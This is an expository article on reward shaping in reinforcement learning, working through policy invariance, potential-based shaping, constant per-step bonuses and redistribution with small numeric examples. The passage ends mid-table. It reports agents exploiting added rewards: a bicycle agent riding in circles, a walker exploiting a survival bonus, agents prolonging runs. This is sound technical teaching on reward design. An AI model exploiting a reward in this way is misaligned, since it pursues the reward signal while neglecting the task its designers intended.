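# Which reward modifications leave optimal policies unchanged and which create incentives

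## Rewards, values and what it means to leave the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a computer program, by giving it a number called a reward after each action and adjusting its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. A designer who finds that an agent learns too slowly, or learns something unwanted, often adds to the original reward, such as a hint that the agent is getting closer to its goal, a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, a penalty for breaking things, or an extra reward when it is switched off. Some of these additions provably leave the best behaviour unchanged, while others make a different behaviour best, which may have little to do with the task.

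### A room with one exit

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward for each such transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A run ends if it reaches a terminal state and otherwise continues forever. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward delayed by t steps multiplied by γ^t. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

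An agent is in a room with one exit. On each step it can stay, which gives a reward of 0, or leave, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the run. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. If the policy is to leave at once, the room has value 5. Staying for one step and then leaving has a return of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the advantage of staying is −0.5.

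An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Its value function, written V⋆, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V⋆(s) = max over a of E[ r + γV⋆(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over chance. The best achievable value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted best value of the next state, averaged over chance. For the room this becomes V⋆ = max(5, 0.9V⋆), and the only solution is 5. The optimal actions in a state are those that reach the maximum, or equivalently those with zero advantage under the optimal policy. One can check whether a change of reward has altered the best behaviour by solving the equation before and after the change and comparing the actions that reach the maximum.

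### Three strengths of "unchanged"

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π from the starting states. J ranks all policies. The strongest condition on a reward change is that it preserves this whole ranking. A weaker condition is that it preserves the set of optimal policies, even if the ranking of other policies changes. A reward change that meets this weaker condition is usually called "policy-invariant". A still weaker condition is that every policy that is optimal under the new reward was already optimal under the old one, though some of the old optimal policies may no longer be optimal.

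In a version of the room with a side door, leaving by the front door is worth 5, leaving by the side door 3 and staying forever 0. Subtracting 4 from the side door's reward leaves the front door best, so the change is policy-invariant, but staying forever (0) is now better than leaving by the side door (−1). This matters if training never finds the front door, because the agent would have left by the side door before the change but stays in the room after it. Skalse and colleagues note that practical learning algorithms often have no guarantee of finding the global optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the entire order of policies.

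Suppose instead that both doors give a reward of 5 and the designer adds 0.1 to the front one. The side door is no longer optimal, but the change meets the one-way condition because the front door was already optimal. That is enough for a designer who wants any one optimal policy, and *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) states invariance in this one-way form. The change does matter if a further consideration, such as the side door being quieter, was supposed to settle the tie. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires both that optimal actions stay optimal and that suboptimal ones stay suboptimal.

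The three strengths differ only when the guarantee concerns one particular task reward. Often a designer wants an addition F that is safe whatever the task reward is. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, call F optimality-preserving if adding it to any reward function, in any MDP with the permitted moves, leaves the set of optimal policies the same. Under this requirement, keeping the optimal set is equivalent to keeping the ranking. If the task reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal and must remain so when F is the only reward, so F has the same expected return under all policies. Adding F to any other reward therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount. The one-way condition becomes equivalent to these two as well. If the task reward is −F, the sum is zero and every policy is optimal for it, so the condition requires every policy to be optimal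 under −F too, which again means that F has the same expected return under all of them.

None of the three covers how fast an agent learns or how it behaves before it reaches the optimum. Forbes and colleagues encountered this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need an artificial curiosity bonus to find any. Such a bonus can change the optimal policy, but several methods convert it into a form that provably does not. None of the existing methods they tested did better than the unconverted bonus. One method adds the bonus during the run and subtracts it all on the last step, scaled up to undo the discounting. With γ = 0.99 and a run of 1,000 steps, the scaling factor is about 23,000, and agents trained this way never scored a point. Another method fades the bonus to zero halfway through training. Its agents did well at first, got rapidly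 worse as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered.

### What it means to create an incentive

A reward change creates an incentive when it makes a previously suboptimal action optimal in some state because of the action's effect on the added term. The action had a negative advantage under the old optimal policy and has an advantage of zero under the new one. This violates the second of the two requirements that Forbes and colleagues set, that suboptimal actions stay suboptimal. Such a change can be intended. For example, a penalty for broken vases is supposed to make the longer route around the vase optimal. It becomes a problem when the same penalty also makes optimal an action that the designer did not have in mind.

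Because returns are sums, the condition for one policy to overtake another is simple arithmetic. Write J for the expected return from the task and J_F for the expected return from the added term alone. A policy π′ that used to be worse than π becomes better exactly when

J_F(π′) − J_F(π) > J(π) − J(π′)

The left side is how much more of the added reward π′ earns, and the right side is how much of the task's reward it loses.

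### Scaling the reward

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the ranking survives intact. Jenner and colleagues note that positive scaling never affects which policies are optimal, no matter what the transition probabilities are. (Multiplying by zero makes all policies tie, and a negative factor turns the ranking upside down.)

The guarantee holds only if the factor multiplies the whole reward. If the reward is a task term plus a bonus, scaling only one of them changes their relative weight, which can change the optimal policy. The guarantee again covers only optimal policies. An agent might instead pick each action with probability proportional to exp(βA⋆(s,a)), where A⋆ is the advantage under the optimal policy and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. Skalse and colleagues show that this agent's behaviour,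 unlike the set of optimal policies, depends on the scale of the reward. In the one-exit room with β = 1, it stays with probability 0.38 on each step. Multiplying the rewards by ten changes the advantage of staying from −0.5 to −5, which lowers that probability to below 0.01.

### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose the designer adds a constant c to the reward on every step. If every run lasts forever, this adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to the return of every policy. If every run lasts exactly T steps, it adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). In both cases every policy gains the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

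Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when the agent decides how long the run lasts. In the room, a bonus of 1 per step raises the return from leaving at once to 5 + 1 = 6, but staying forever now returns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In terms of the inequality above, staying gives up 5 of task reward and gains 9 more of the bonus. The best policy is now never to leave, even though the designer may have meant only to raise every reward slightly.

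| Policy | Original reward | 1 added on every step | 1 added on every step, but 10 on the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Stay one step, then leave | 4.5 | 6.4 | 14.5 |
| Stay forever | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A negative constant has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent can quit now for 5, or work for one step for no reward and then finish for 6, which is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 after discounting, so working is better. If 1 is subtracted from the reward at every step, quitting is worth 4 and working is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so quitting is better. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, state that subtracting a large enough constant makes it optimal to end the run as quickly as possible, while adding a large enough constant encourages the agent to prolong it.

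The last column of the table shows their remedy. A terminal state is equivalent to a state that loops back to itself forever with zero reward, so a constant added to every step should also be added to those imaginary steps. Their discounted total can be added on the step that ends the run, which then gets c/(1 − γ), here 10, instead of c. Every policy's return rises by 10, and leaving at once is best again, by the same margin of 0.5 over leaving one step later. The correction is a special case of potential-based shaping, a family of additions that cancel out over a run. This version needs γ below 1, since otherwise it divides by zero.

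This problem arises in practice, often when nobody meant to add a constant. In imitation learning, the agent infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, and some formulas for this produce rewards that are all positive or all negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared these on several small navigation tasks. With all-positive rewards, the agents failed to learn the task and their runs always lasted to the time limit. All-negative rewards did better where finishing the task was the only way to end a run, but where there were other ways, runs were short and the success rate was low. The test suite *DERAIL* (2020) isolates this fault with two three-state tasks, one that gives a reward of +1 on every step and one that gives −1. An algorithm biased towards ending runs early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1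 task.

Sometimes designers add the constant deliberately. Simulated walking robots commonly get a survival bonus for each time step they stay upright. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a two-legged walker and scored the resulting policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 did best by a wide margin. With no bonus the agent struggled to discover a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5 it exploited the bonus and neglected the other parts of the reward. So an addition can make learning work even without a guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged, which is the converse of what happened in Montezuma's Revenge.

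### The test for any added term

As with the constant bonus, the test for any other added reward is whether its total, discounted and summed over the run, depends on anything the agent can influence. The total can vary with luck or the starting state, since the agent controls neither. If its expected value is the same under every policy, the ranking of policies stays the same. For a constant bonus, the total depends only on the length of the run, so what matters is whether the agent controls that length. For other additions, the total may depend on the states the agent passes through, or on its state when someone computes the added reward.

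A "yes" means that an incentive is possible, but whether one appears depends on the sizes of the rewards. In the room, with a bonus of 0.5 per step, leaving is worth 5.5 and staying forever is worth 5. Staying becomes better only when the bonus exceeds 5/9. Forbes and colleagues use this leeway in a method that lets the total bonus depend on the agent's actions and corrects it only where it would make a worse action preferable or stop an optimal action from being preferable. One variant beat the plain curiosity bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. But the correction uses estimates of the task's own values, so a designer who lacks or distrusts those estimates needs a modification for which the answer is "no".

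## Potential-based shaping and why it cancels out

Potential-based shaping adds hints to a reward so that the hints' total over a run is the same whatever the agent does. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published it in 1999, a year after a bicycle experiment showed how badly other hints can go wrong.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride to a goal. An agent rewarded only on arrival may ride for a very long time before it learns anything about where to go. So in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On every lap it collected the reward while heading towards the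 goal and lost nothing on the way back.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with four positions in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move to the right that stops short of the goal. Going straight from the far end to the goal then earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But a step to the right and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat that pair of moves forever, so its total has no upper limit. Subtracting 3 from the reward for each move to the left fixes this. The pair of moves then earns −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

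### The theorem

The general form of this cure starts from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state. Any function will do, though a designer would normally choose one that is higher in more promising states, such as minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding this F to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The result holds for every task reward and all transition probabilities, even if Φ is a poor guide to the task. For runs that never end, it requires γ to be below 1 and Φ to be bounded; for runs that end, it requires Φ to be zero in every terminal state.

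One proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards along a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … Over T steps the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves. The discount is the same both times, so the two terms cancel (a telescoping sum). As the run gets longer, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies, including which ones are optimal.

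The other proof works state by state. The optimal Q-function of the original task satisfies

Q⋆(s,a) = E[ r + γ max over a′ of Q⋆(s′,a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the expectation and subtract it again. Since Φ(s′) does not depend on the next action a′, the subtracted copy can go inside the maximum:

Q⋆(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of (Q⋆(s′,a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

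This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward r + F, with Q⋆ − Φ as the Q-function. The equation has only one solution, so the optimal Q-function under the shaped reward is Q⋆(s,a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, subtracting it leaves the same actions optimal in every state.

For example, if the one-exit room has a potential of 4 and the outside has a potential of 0, leaving now earns 5 − 4 = 1. Staying for a step earns 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4, and leaving after that brings the total to −0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.5. Shaping lowers both returns by 4, from 5 and 4.5, so leaving at once is still better by 0.5.

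The same subtraction applies to the Q-function and value function of any policy. Advantages are differences between the two, so shaping does not change them. As the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out, near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, since a policy that falls short of the best return by some amount under the original reward falls short by the same amount under the shaped one.

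Porteus proved a similar result in operations research in 1975, under the name "transformation method", and also described changes to the transition probabilities that preserve the optimal policy. Ng and his colleagues added a converse in 1999.

### What a loop earns

Without discounting, the potentials around a loop cancel completely, so the loop earns no shaping reward and shaping gives the agent no reason to go round in circles. People often explain the theorem this way, but the explanation doesn't hold with discounting, because the potentials generally no longer cancel completely.

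Take three states A, B and C with potentials 0, 1 and 2, and let γ be 0.9. An agent goes round from A to B to C and back to A. The shaping rewards are

- A to B: 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9
- B to C: 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8
- C to A: 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2

Starting from A, the discounted sum for one lap is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0. Starting from B, it is 0.8 − 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 0.9 = −0.271, because the −2 reward comes earlier and is discounted less. In general, a lap of n steps from state s earns a discounted sum of (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is zero only if γ is 1 or the starting potential is 0.

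| Starting state | Potential | One lap | Laps forever | Standing still for three steps | Standing still forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −0.271 | −1 | −0.271 | −1 |
| C | 2 | −0.542 | −2 | −0.542 | −2 |

The last two columns are for an agent that can also stay where it is. At B, each step of standing still earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, and three of them come to −0.271 after discounting, the same as a lap. The agent would get this total for any three steps that start and end at B, so it has no reason to go round the loop.

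A lap from A can even earn a positive amount, such as 0.542 when all three potentials are lowered by 2, to −2, −1 and 0. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the shaping. This is right only if "net benefit" means an advantage over the agent's other options rather than a total above zero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes much the same correction, noting that single moves around a loop may earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total return by looping.

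The factor γ is easy to leave out, and Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, stress that it must be the same discount factor that the agent learns with. Suppose a designer uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the agent discounts by 0.9. Going from A to B to C and then standing still now earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, because standing still at C no longer brings a negative reward. Staying at A earns 0. The mistake in effect adds a bonus on every step the agent spends in a high-potential state, and if the task reward is small enough, the agent will go to C and stay there.

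### The converse

Ng and his colleagues also showed that if F cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then adding F makes a suboptimal policy optimal for some transition probabilities and some task reward. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) uses a version of the proof that needs only three states.

Call them the start, the middle and the end. From the start, the agent can go straight to the end or take a detour through the middle, and once at the end it stays there. Assume that F is zero for staying at the end. (If it isn't, subtract that amount from F on every step, which changes nothing that matters in runs that last forever.) Let Δ be the extra shaping reward for the detour:

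Δ = F(start, middle) + γF(middle, end) − F(start, end)

If Δ were zero for every choice of start and middle, F would be potential-based, with Φ(s) = −F(s, end). So if F is not potential-based, Δ is nonzero for some choice. Suppose the task gives a reward of Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for anything else. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 under the task reward, but adding F makes the detour better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the two routes swap roles.

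A bonus like the one for the bicycle is easy to detect this way. If F gives 1 for moving from the start to the middle and 0 for any other move, then Δ is 1 and the task reward is 0.5 for going straight to the end. Without the bonus, the direct route earns 0.5 and the detour earns 0. The bonus raises the detour's total to 1 and leaves the direct route's at 0.5.

The proof constructs an environment and a task for each F, so it doesn't show that a particular F changes the optimal policy in an environment the designer already knows. For example, if the run ends when the agent leaves the one-exit room, a bonus of 0.5 for every step in the room is not potential-based, but leaving at once remains optimal. Similarly, a robot might get an extra reward whenever it rains, though nothing it does affects the weather. This bonus isn't potential-based either, because two runs from the same state can earn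 very different amounts of it, but its expected total is the same under every policy. Ng and his colleagues allow for such cases, claiming only that additions that aren't potential-based may mislead unless one assumes more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, by Skalse and colleagues, characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

The original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, so any action might lead from any state to any other. Real designers usually know more. Someone building a maze may not know where the walls are but does know that the agent can't jump across the maze in one step. Jenner and colleagues proved that this kind of knowledge is not enough to make other additions safe. Bounded potential-based terms are still the only additions that are safe for every task as long as,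 whenever a state has two possible successors, the designer cannot rule out that the agent can choose between them by taking different actions. Other additions can be safe if the designer knows what the agent cannot control, as with the rain, or knows the task's own rewards, as with the bonus in the room.

The same work gives a way to test whether a given F is potential-based without guessing a potential. The test compares the discounted shaping rewards of two two-step routes that start in the same state and end in the same state. If F is potential-based, the two totals are always equal. Conversely, if the totals are equal for every such pair of routes, F is potential-based, provided that after any two different moves from a state the agent could reach a common state with one more step. On Klassen's row of positions, a step to the right and a step back earn 3 in hints, while standing still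 for two steps, if the rules allow it, earns none, so that bonus is not potential-based.

### Shaping as a first guess

If shaping can't change which policy is best, what is it good for? Wiewiora's answer is that it does the same job as a better starting guess. His paper concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s,a) for each state and action. After each move, it changes the entry for that state and action by a fraction of the error

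r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

which is the difference between what the move now appears to be worth and what the table had predicted.

Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards and starts with a table of zeros, while another receives only the task reward but starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. Given the same experience, they make the same corrections. If both leave the room with a potential of 4, the shaped learner gets 5 − 4 = 1 where its table had 0, and the other gets 5 where its table had 4, so both errors are 1. If they stay, the shaped learner gets −0.4 against a prediction of 0, and the other gets 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 against a prediction of 4, so both errors are −0.4.

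Wiewiora proves by induction that the two tables always change by equal amounts. If they have done so up to some step, the unshaped learner's entries are still higher by exactly Φ. This adds γΦ(s′) to its error through the next state's value and subtracts Φ(s) through the current one's. The shaping reward adds the same amount to the other learner's error, so the next changes are equal too. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s) for every action in a state s, and any rule that picks actions by comparing their values in a state gives both learners the same probabilities. Such rules include always taking the highest-valued action, usually taking it but occasionally acting at random, and the exponential rule from the previous section.

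Shaping, like a starting guess, influences what the agent tries first, until experience overrides that influence. The potential can guide the agent well or badly early on, but its only lasting effect on the learned values is the constant shift in each state. For tasks with a manageable number of states, Wiewiora suggests that designers skip the shaping rewards and put Φ into the table as the initial values.

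The ideal guess for Φ is V⋆, which makes the value of the shaped task zero everywhere. In the room this means a potential of 5. Staying then earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 and leaving earns 5 − 5 = 0, so the agent can tell which action is better from the immediate reward alone. A designer who knew V⋆ would not need to train an agent, so the practical advice is to use a rough approximation. Klassen describes one from the 1999 paper for a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time. The potential is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. If the agent has to collect a series of flags in order, the potential can instead depend on how many flags it already has.

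A potential that underestimates the value of states can also make learning very slow, and the theorem does not prevent this. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to find a goal as quickly as possible. If the initial Q-values are below the true ones, finding the goal even once may take time exponential in the number of states and actions. If they are too high and moves have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially, because each action that turns out worse than estimated pushes the agent to try another.

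Bahrpeyma warns against carrying the equivalence over to every modern method. It holds for Q-learning, Sarsa and similar algorithms when they store their estimates in a table. With a neural network, an update for one state changes the estimates for others. The theorem about optimal policies still holds, but one can no longer assume that shaping and good initial estimates lead to the same behaviour during learning.

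### Potentials that change during training

Many designers would like to improve the potential as they go, for example by using the agent's own estimates of value. The 1999 theorem assumes that Φ stays fixed, and some researchers believed that an agent could not settle down before its potential did. Devlin and Kudenko showed that it can. Let the potential depend on time as well as state, and write t and t′ for the times at which the agent arrives at s and s′. The shaping reward becomes

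F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t)

The proof by summation is almost the same as before. The terms cancel because the number added when the agent enters a state is also the number subtracted when it leaves, even if the state has a different potential on the next visit. The return again shifts by a constant, which is minus the first state's potential at the start.

They tested this with random potentials in a maze where each step gave a reward of −1, reaching the goal gave 100 and the shortest route took 41 steps. In one version, a state got a new potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered it. In the other, the potential ranged from 0 to the agent's distance from the goal, which tended to reward moving away. The potentials never converged in either version. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 runs each, agents learned the 41-step route with or without shaping, but the shaped agents took longer.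 The delay is consistent with shaping acting as guidance, since these potentials contained either no information or bad information.

However, Wiewiora's equivalence fails when potentials change during training, because a table filled in beforehand can't contain potentials the designer chooses later. Once a potential has changed, the two learners correct their value for the action they just tried by different amounts, so they may rank the actions differently. Devlin and Kudenko note that for a single agent, under the usual conditions for convergence, this difference is temporary and affects only exploration.

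Modern training can easily break the requirement to subtract the same number that was credited, because many algorithms store past moves and learn from them again later. If a program keeps the old potential for the state the agent left but looks up the current one for the state it entered, the terms no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this from recomputing both potentials with the current Φ, which gives valid shaping at each moment. The learner then faces a series of slightly different problems, however, and the theorem doesn't establish how well it handles them. He also cautions that if the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger process in which those estimates are part of the state, and not automatically to the original environment.

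### Several agents

When several agents act in the same environment, there is usually no single best policy, because what is best for one depends on what the others do. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Lu and his colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of such a game unchanged, even if each agent has its own potential. This is because, when the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP, in which shaping does not change its best replies. Lu and his colleagues also proved the converse, by putting the three-state detour into a game where only one player's choice matters. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, had already published a proof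 that the equilibria are unchanged, but not of the converse.

This guarantee is limited because a game can have several equilibria, some much better than others. In their 2012 paper, Devlin and Kudenko used a small game in which the first agent chooses between a safe branch, worth 5, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Playing safe and coordinating on the risky branch are both equilibria. Without shaping, the agents learned the better equilibrium less than 10% of the time. They learned it more often with random potentials, drawn anew each time an agent entered a state. The agents never settled on failing to coordinate, which is not an equilibrium, even when the potentials strongly favoured that state.

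The random potentials contained no useful advice, so the improvement came only from the different exploration they caused. In another game, the same change might just as well lead to a worse equilibrium. Changing how a single agent explores has no lasting effect as long as learning reaches the optimum, but with two agents it can determine which equilibrium they reach, even though the shaping cancels out of every comparison that defines an equilibrium.

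## All the harmless changes, and what adding a value function does

Potential-based shaping is safe in every environment because it does not depend on how the environment works. A designer who knows the transition probabilities of one particular environment can change the reward in other ways without changing the best behaviour. Two theorems describe all the harmless changes, one for those that keep the whole ranking of policies and one for those that keep the optimal policies but may reorder the others. We can also use them to work out what happens when a designer adds a value function, a Q-function or an advantage to a reward.

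The examples use the room with two doors. Leaving by the front door gives a reward of 5, leaving by the side door gives 3, and both end the run. Staying gives 0, and γ is 0.9.

### Moving reward between outcomes

Suppose the front door sometimes sticks. An agent that tries it gets out with probability 0.8 and earns 5, and otherwise stays in the room and earns 0. An attempt therefore earns 4 on average. The designer could instead give 4 for every attempt, or 0 when the door opens and 20 when it sticks. The average would still be 4, so the agent would have the same reason to try the door.

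Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the random next state. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by S′-redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

E[ R₁(s,a,S′) ] = E[ R₂(s,a,S′) ]

The Bellman equation uses only the average reward of each action, so redistribution leaves every Q-value unchanged. (Shaping lowers all the Q-values in a state by the same amount.) Conversely, solving the equation for the reward gives the average reward of each action from the Q-values, so two rewards that give a policy the same Q-function can differ only by redistribution.

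Redistribution also covers any change to the reward for a move that cannot happen, since such a move has probability zero. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, no redistribution is possible, because the reward must be the same for every outcome.

### Everything that keeps the ranking

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when some combination of potential-based shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. The proof assumes a finite environment in which the agent can reach every state.

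Their proof counts dimensions, but there is a shorter route to the same result. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the average rewards, where each weight is the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Because the returns are linear in these weights, two rewards that rank all policies alike must give returns that differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Take out the factor, which is the scaling. What remains is an added term F whose expected total is the same under every policy. Let W(s) be that total for a run that starts in s. No action affects it, so

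W(s) = E[ F(s,a,S′) + γW(S′) ] for every action a

F therefore has the same average as W(s) − γW(S′), which is a shaping reward with potential −W. The rest of F averages to zero for every action, so it is a redistribution.

The rainy-weather bonus from the previous section is an example. It isn't potential-based, but a designer who knows the weather probabilities can split it into two parts. The first is a shaping term whose potential is the negative of the expected future bonus. The second is random variation from the actual weather, which averages to zero.

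### Keeping only the optimal policies

Many more changes are possible if only the optimal policies have to stay the same. Skalse and colleagues describe them as follows. Pick any function Ψ of the state, with Ψ = 0 in terminal states. Then choose any new reward R₂ such that

E[ R₂(s,a,S′) + γΨ(S′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were optimal under the old reward and for no others. They call this an optimality-preserving transformation.

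The proof starts from the fact that every state has at least one optimal action, so Ψ(s) equals the maximum of the left side over all actions. This is the Bellman optimality equation for R₂, which has only one solution, so Ψ is the optimal value function of R₂. The actions that reach the maximum are optimal under R₂, and by construction they are also the optimal actions under the original reward. Conversely, if R₂ has the same optimal policies as the original reward, its optimal value function satisfies the conditions on Ψ.

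In the room, if the front door no longer sticks and Ψ = 2, the reward for the front door must be exactly 2. The reward for the side door can be anything below 2, and the reward for each step of staying can be anything below 0.2, since 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2. For example, a designer could choose 2 for the front door, −10 for the side door and 0.1 for each step in the room. This changes the value of staying forever from 0 to 1 and the value of the side door from 3 to −10, but the front door is still best.

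To design a reward change from this description, a designer has to know which actions are optimal in every state, and someone who knows that has already solved the task. The description is mainly useful for checking a change that someone proposes for other reasons.

| Change | What stays the same | Must the designer know the transitions? | Must the designer know the discount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number | The ranking | No | No |
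| Potential-based shaping | The ranking | No | Yes |
| S′-redistribution | The ranking and every Q-value | Yes | No |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | The optimal policies | Yes | Yes |

### When the designer misjudges the environment

One version of the sticking door gives a reward of 0 when it opens and 20 when it sticks. If someone oils the hinges so that it always opens, the front door becomes slightly better under the original reward, at 5. Under the redistributed reward it gives 0, so the agent should take the side door for 3.

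A much smaller error can do as much damage if the rewards are large enough. Suppose the designer gives −76 when the door opens and 324 when it sticks. If the door opens with probability 0.8, the average is −60.8 + 64.8 = 4, as before. If the true probability is 0.81, the average is zero, and the side door is best again. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every action whose outcome probabilities differ between two environments, a redistribution that is harmless in the first can give any average reward in the second. This is possible because, as in this example, the two sets of probabilities give two independent equations for the rewards, which always have a solution.

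These results matter most for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from an agent's behaviour. Two rewards that differ by a harmless change can produce the same behaviour, so the program may learn either one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If two environments differ even slightly in their transition probabilities, rewards that nobody could tell apart in the first can be at a distance of 1 in the second. This contradicts their 2023 paper, in which they presumed that a small error about the environment would lead to a similar ranking of policies.

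Their example is a slippery grid, where an agent that heads right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Two different reward functions both give an average reward of 1 for heading right, −1 for heading left and 0 for heading up or down. If the grid stops being slippery, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left.

This is a worst case. With rewards of 0 and 20, a change from 0.8 to 0.81 lowers the average only from 4 to 3.8, which changes nothing in the room. A designer who keeps rewards small therefore has some protection against small errors, although the theorem does not guarantee any.

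Using the wrong discount in a shaping reward can similarly create unintended incentives, as the previous section showed for a designer who leaves the discount out altogether. Skalse and Abate's 2023 proof gives the size of the unintended reward for any error. Let the potential be X in one state and zero elsewhere, and suppose the designer builds the shaping reward with discount γ₁ while the agent learns with γ₂. The agent gets γ₁X on entering the state, but it would have to get γ₂X to cancel the discounted loss of X on leaving. Each entry thus brings an unintended reward of X(γ₁ − γ₂). If γ₁ is too high, the agent has a reason to enter high-potential states repeatedly, and if it is too low, the agent has a reason to avoid them.

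With γ₁ = 0.95 and γ₂ = 0.9, a potential of 4 in the room is harmless, because leaving by the front door earns 5 − 4 = 1, while staying forever earns −0.2 per step, or −2 in total. A potential of 20 makes staying the better choice, since leaving then earns −15 and staying forever earns −10. Value functions used as potentials are often large. An agent that earns 1 per step forever with a discount of 0.99 has a value of 100, so an error of 0.005 in the discount creates a false reward of 0.5 per step, half the agent's actual reward.

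### Adding the values of another reward

Now suppose the front door swings into a vase. In addition to the task's reward R, the designer writes an auxiliary reward Rᵢ that gives 4 for leaving by the side door and 0 for everything else. Let Vᵢ and Qᵢ be the value function and Q-function of Rᵢ under a fixed policy, here the optimal one for Rᵢ. This policy leaves by the side door at once, so Vᵢ is 4 in the room and 0 outside. Qᵢ is 0 for the front door, 4 for the side door and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for staying.

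The designer could add any of several quantities to the task reward. The table gives the resulting returns.

| Added on each step | Front door at once | Side door at once | Stay forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Rᵢ | 5 | 7 | 0 |
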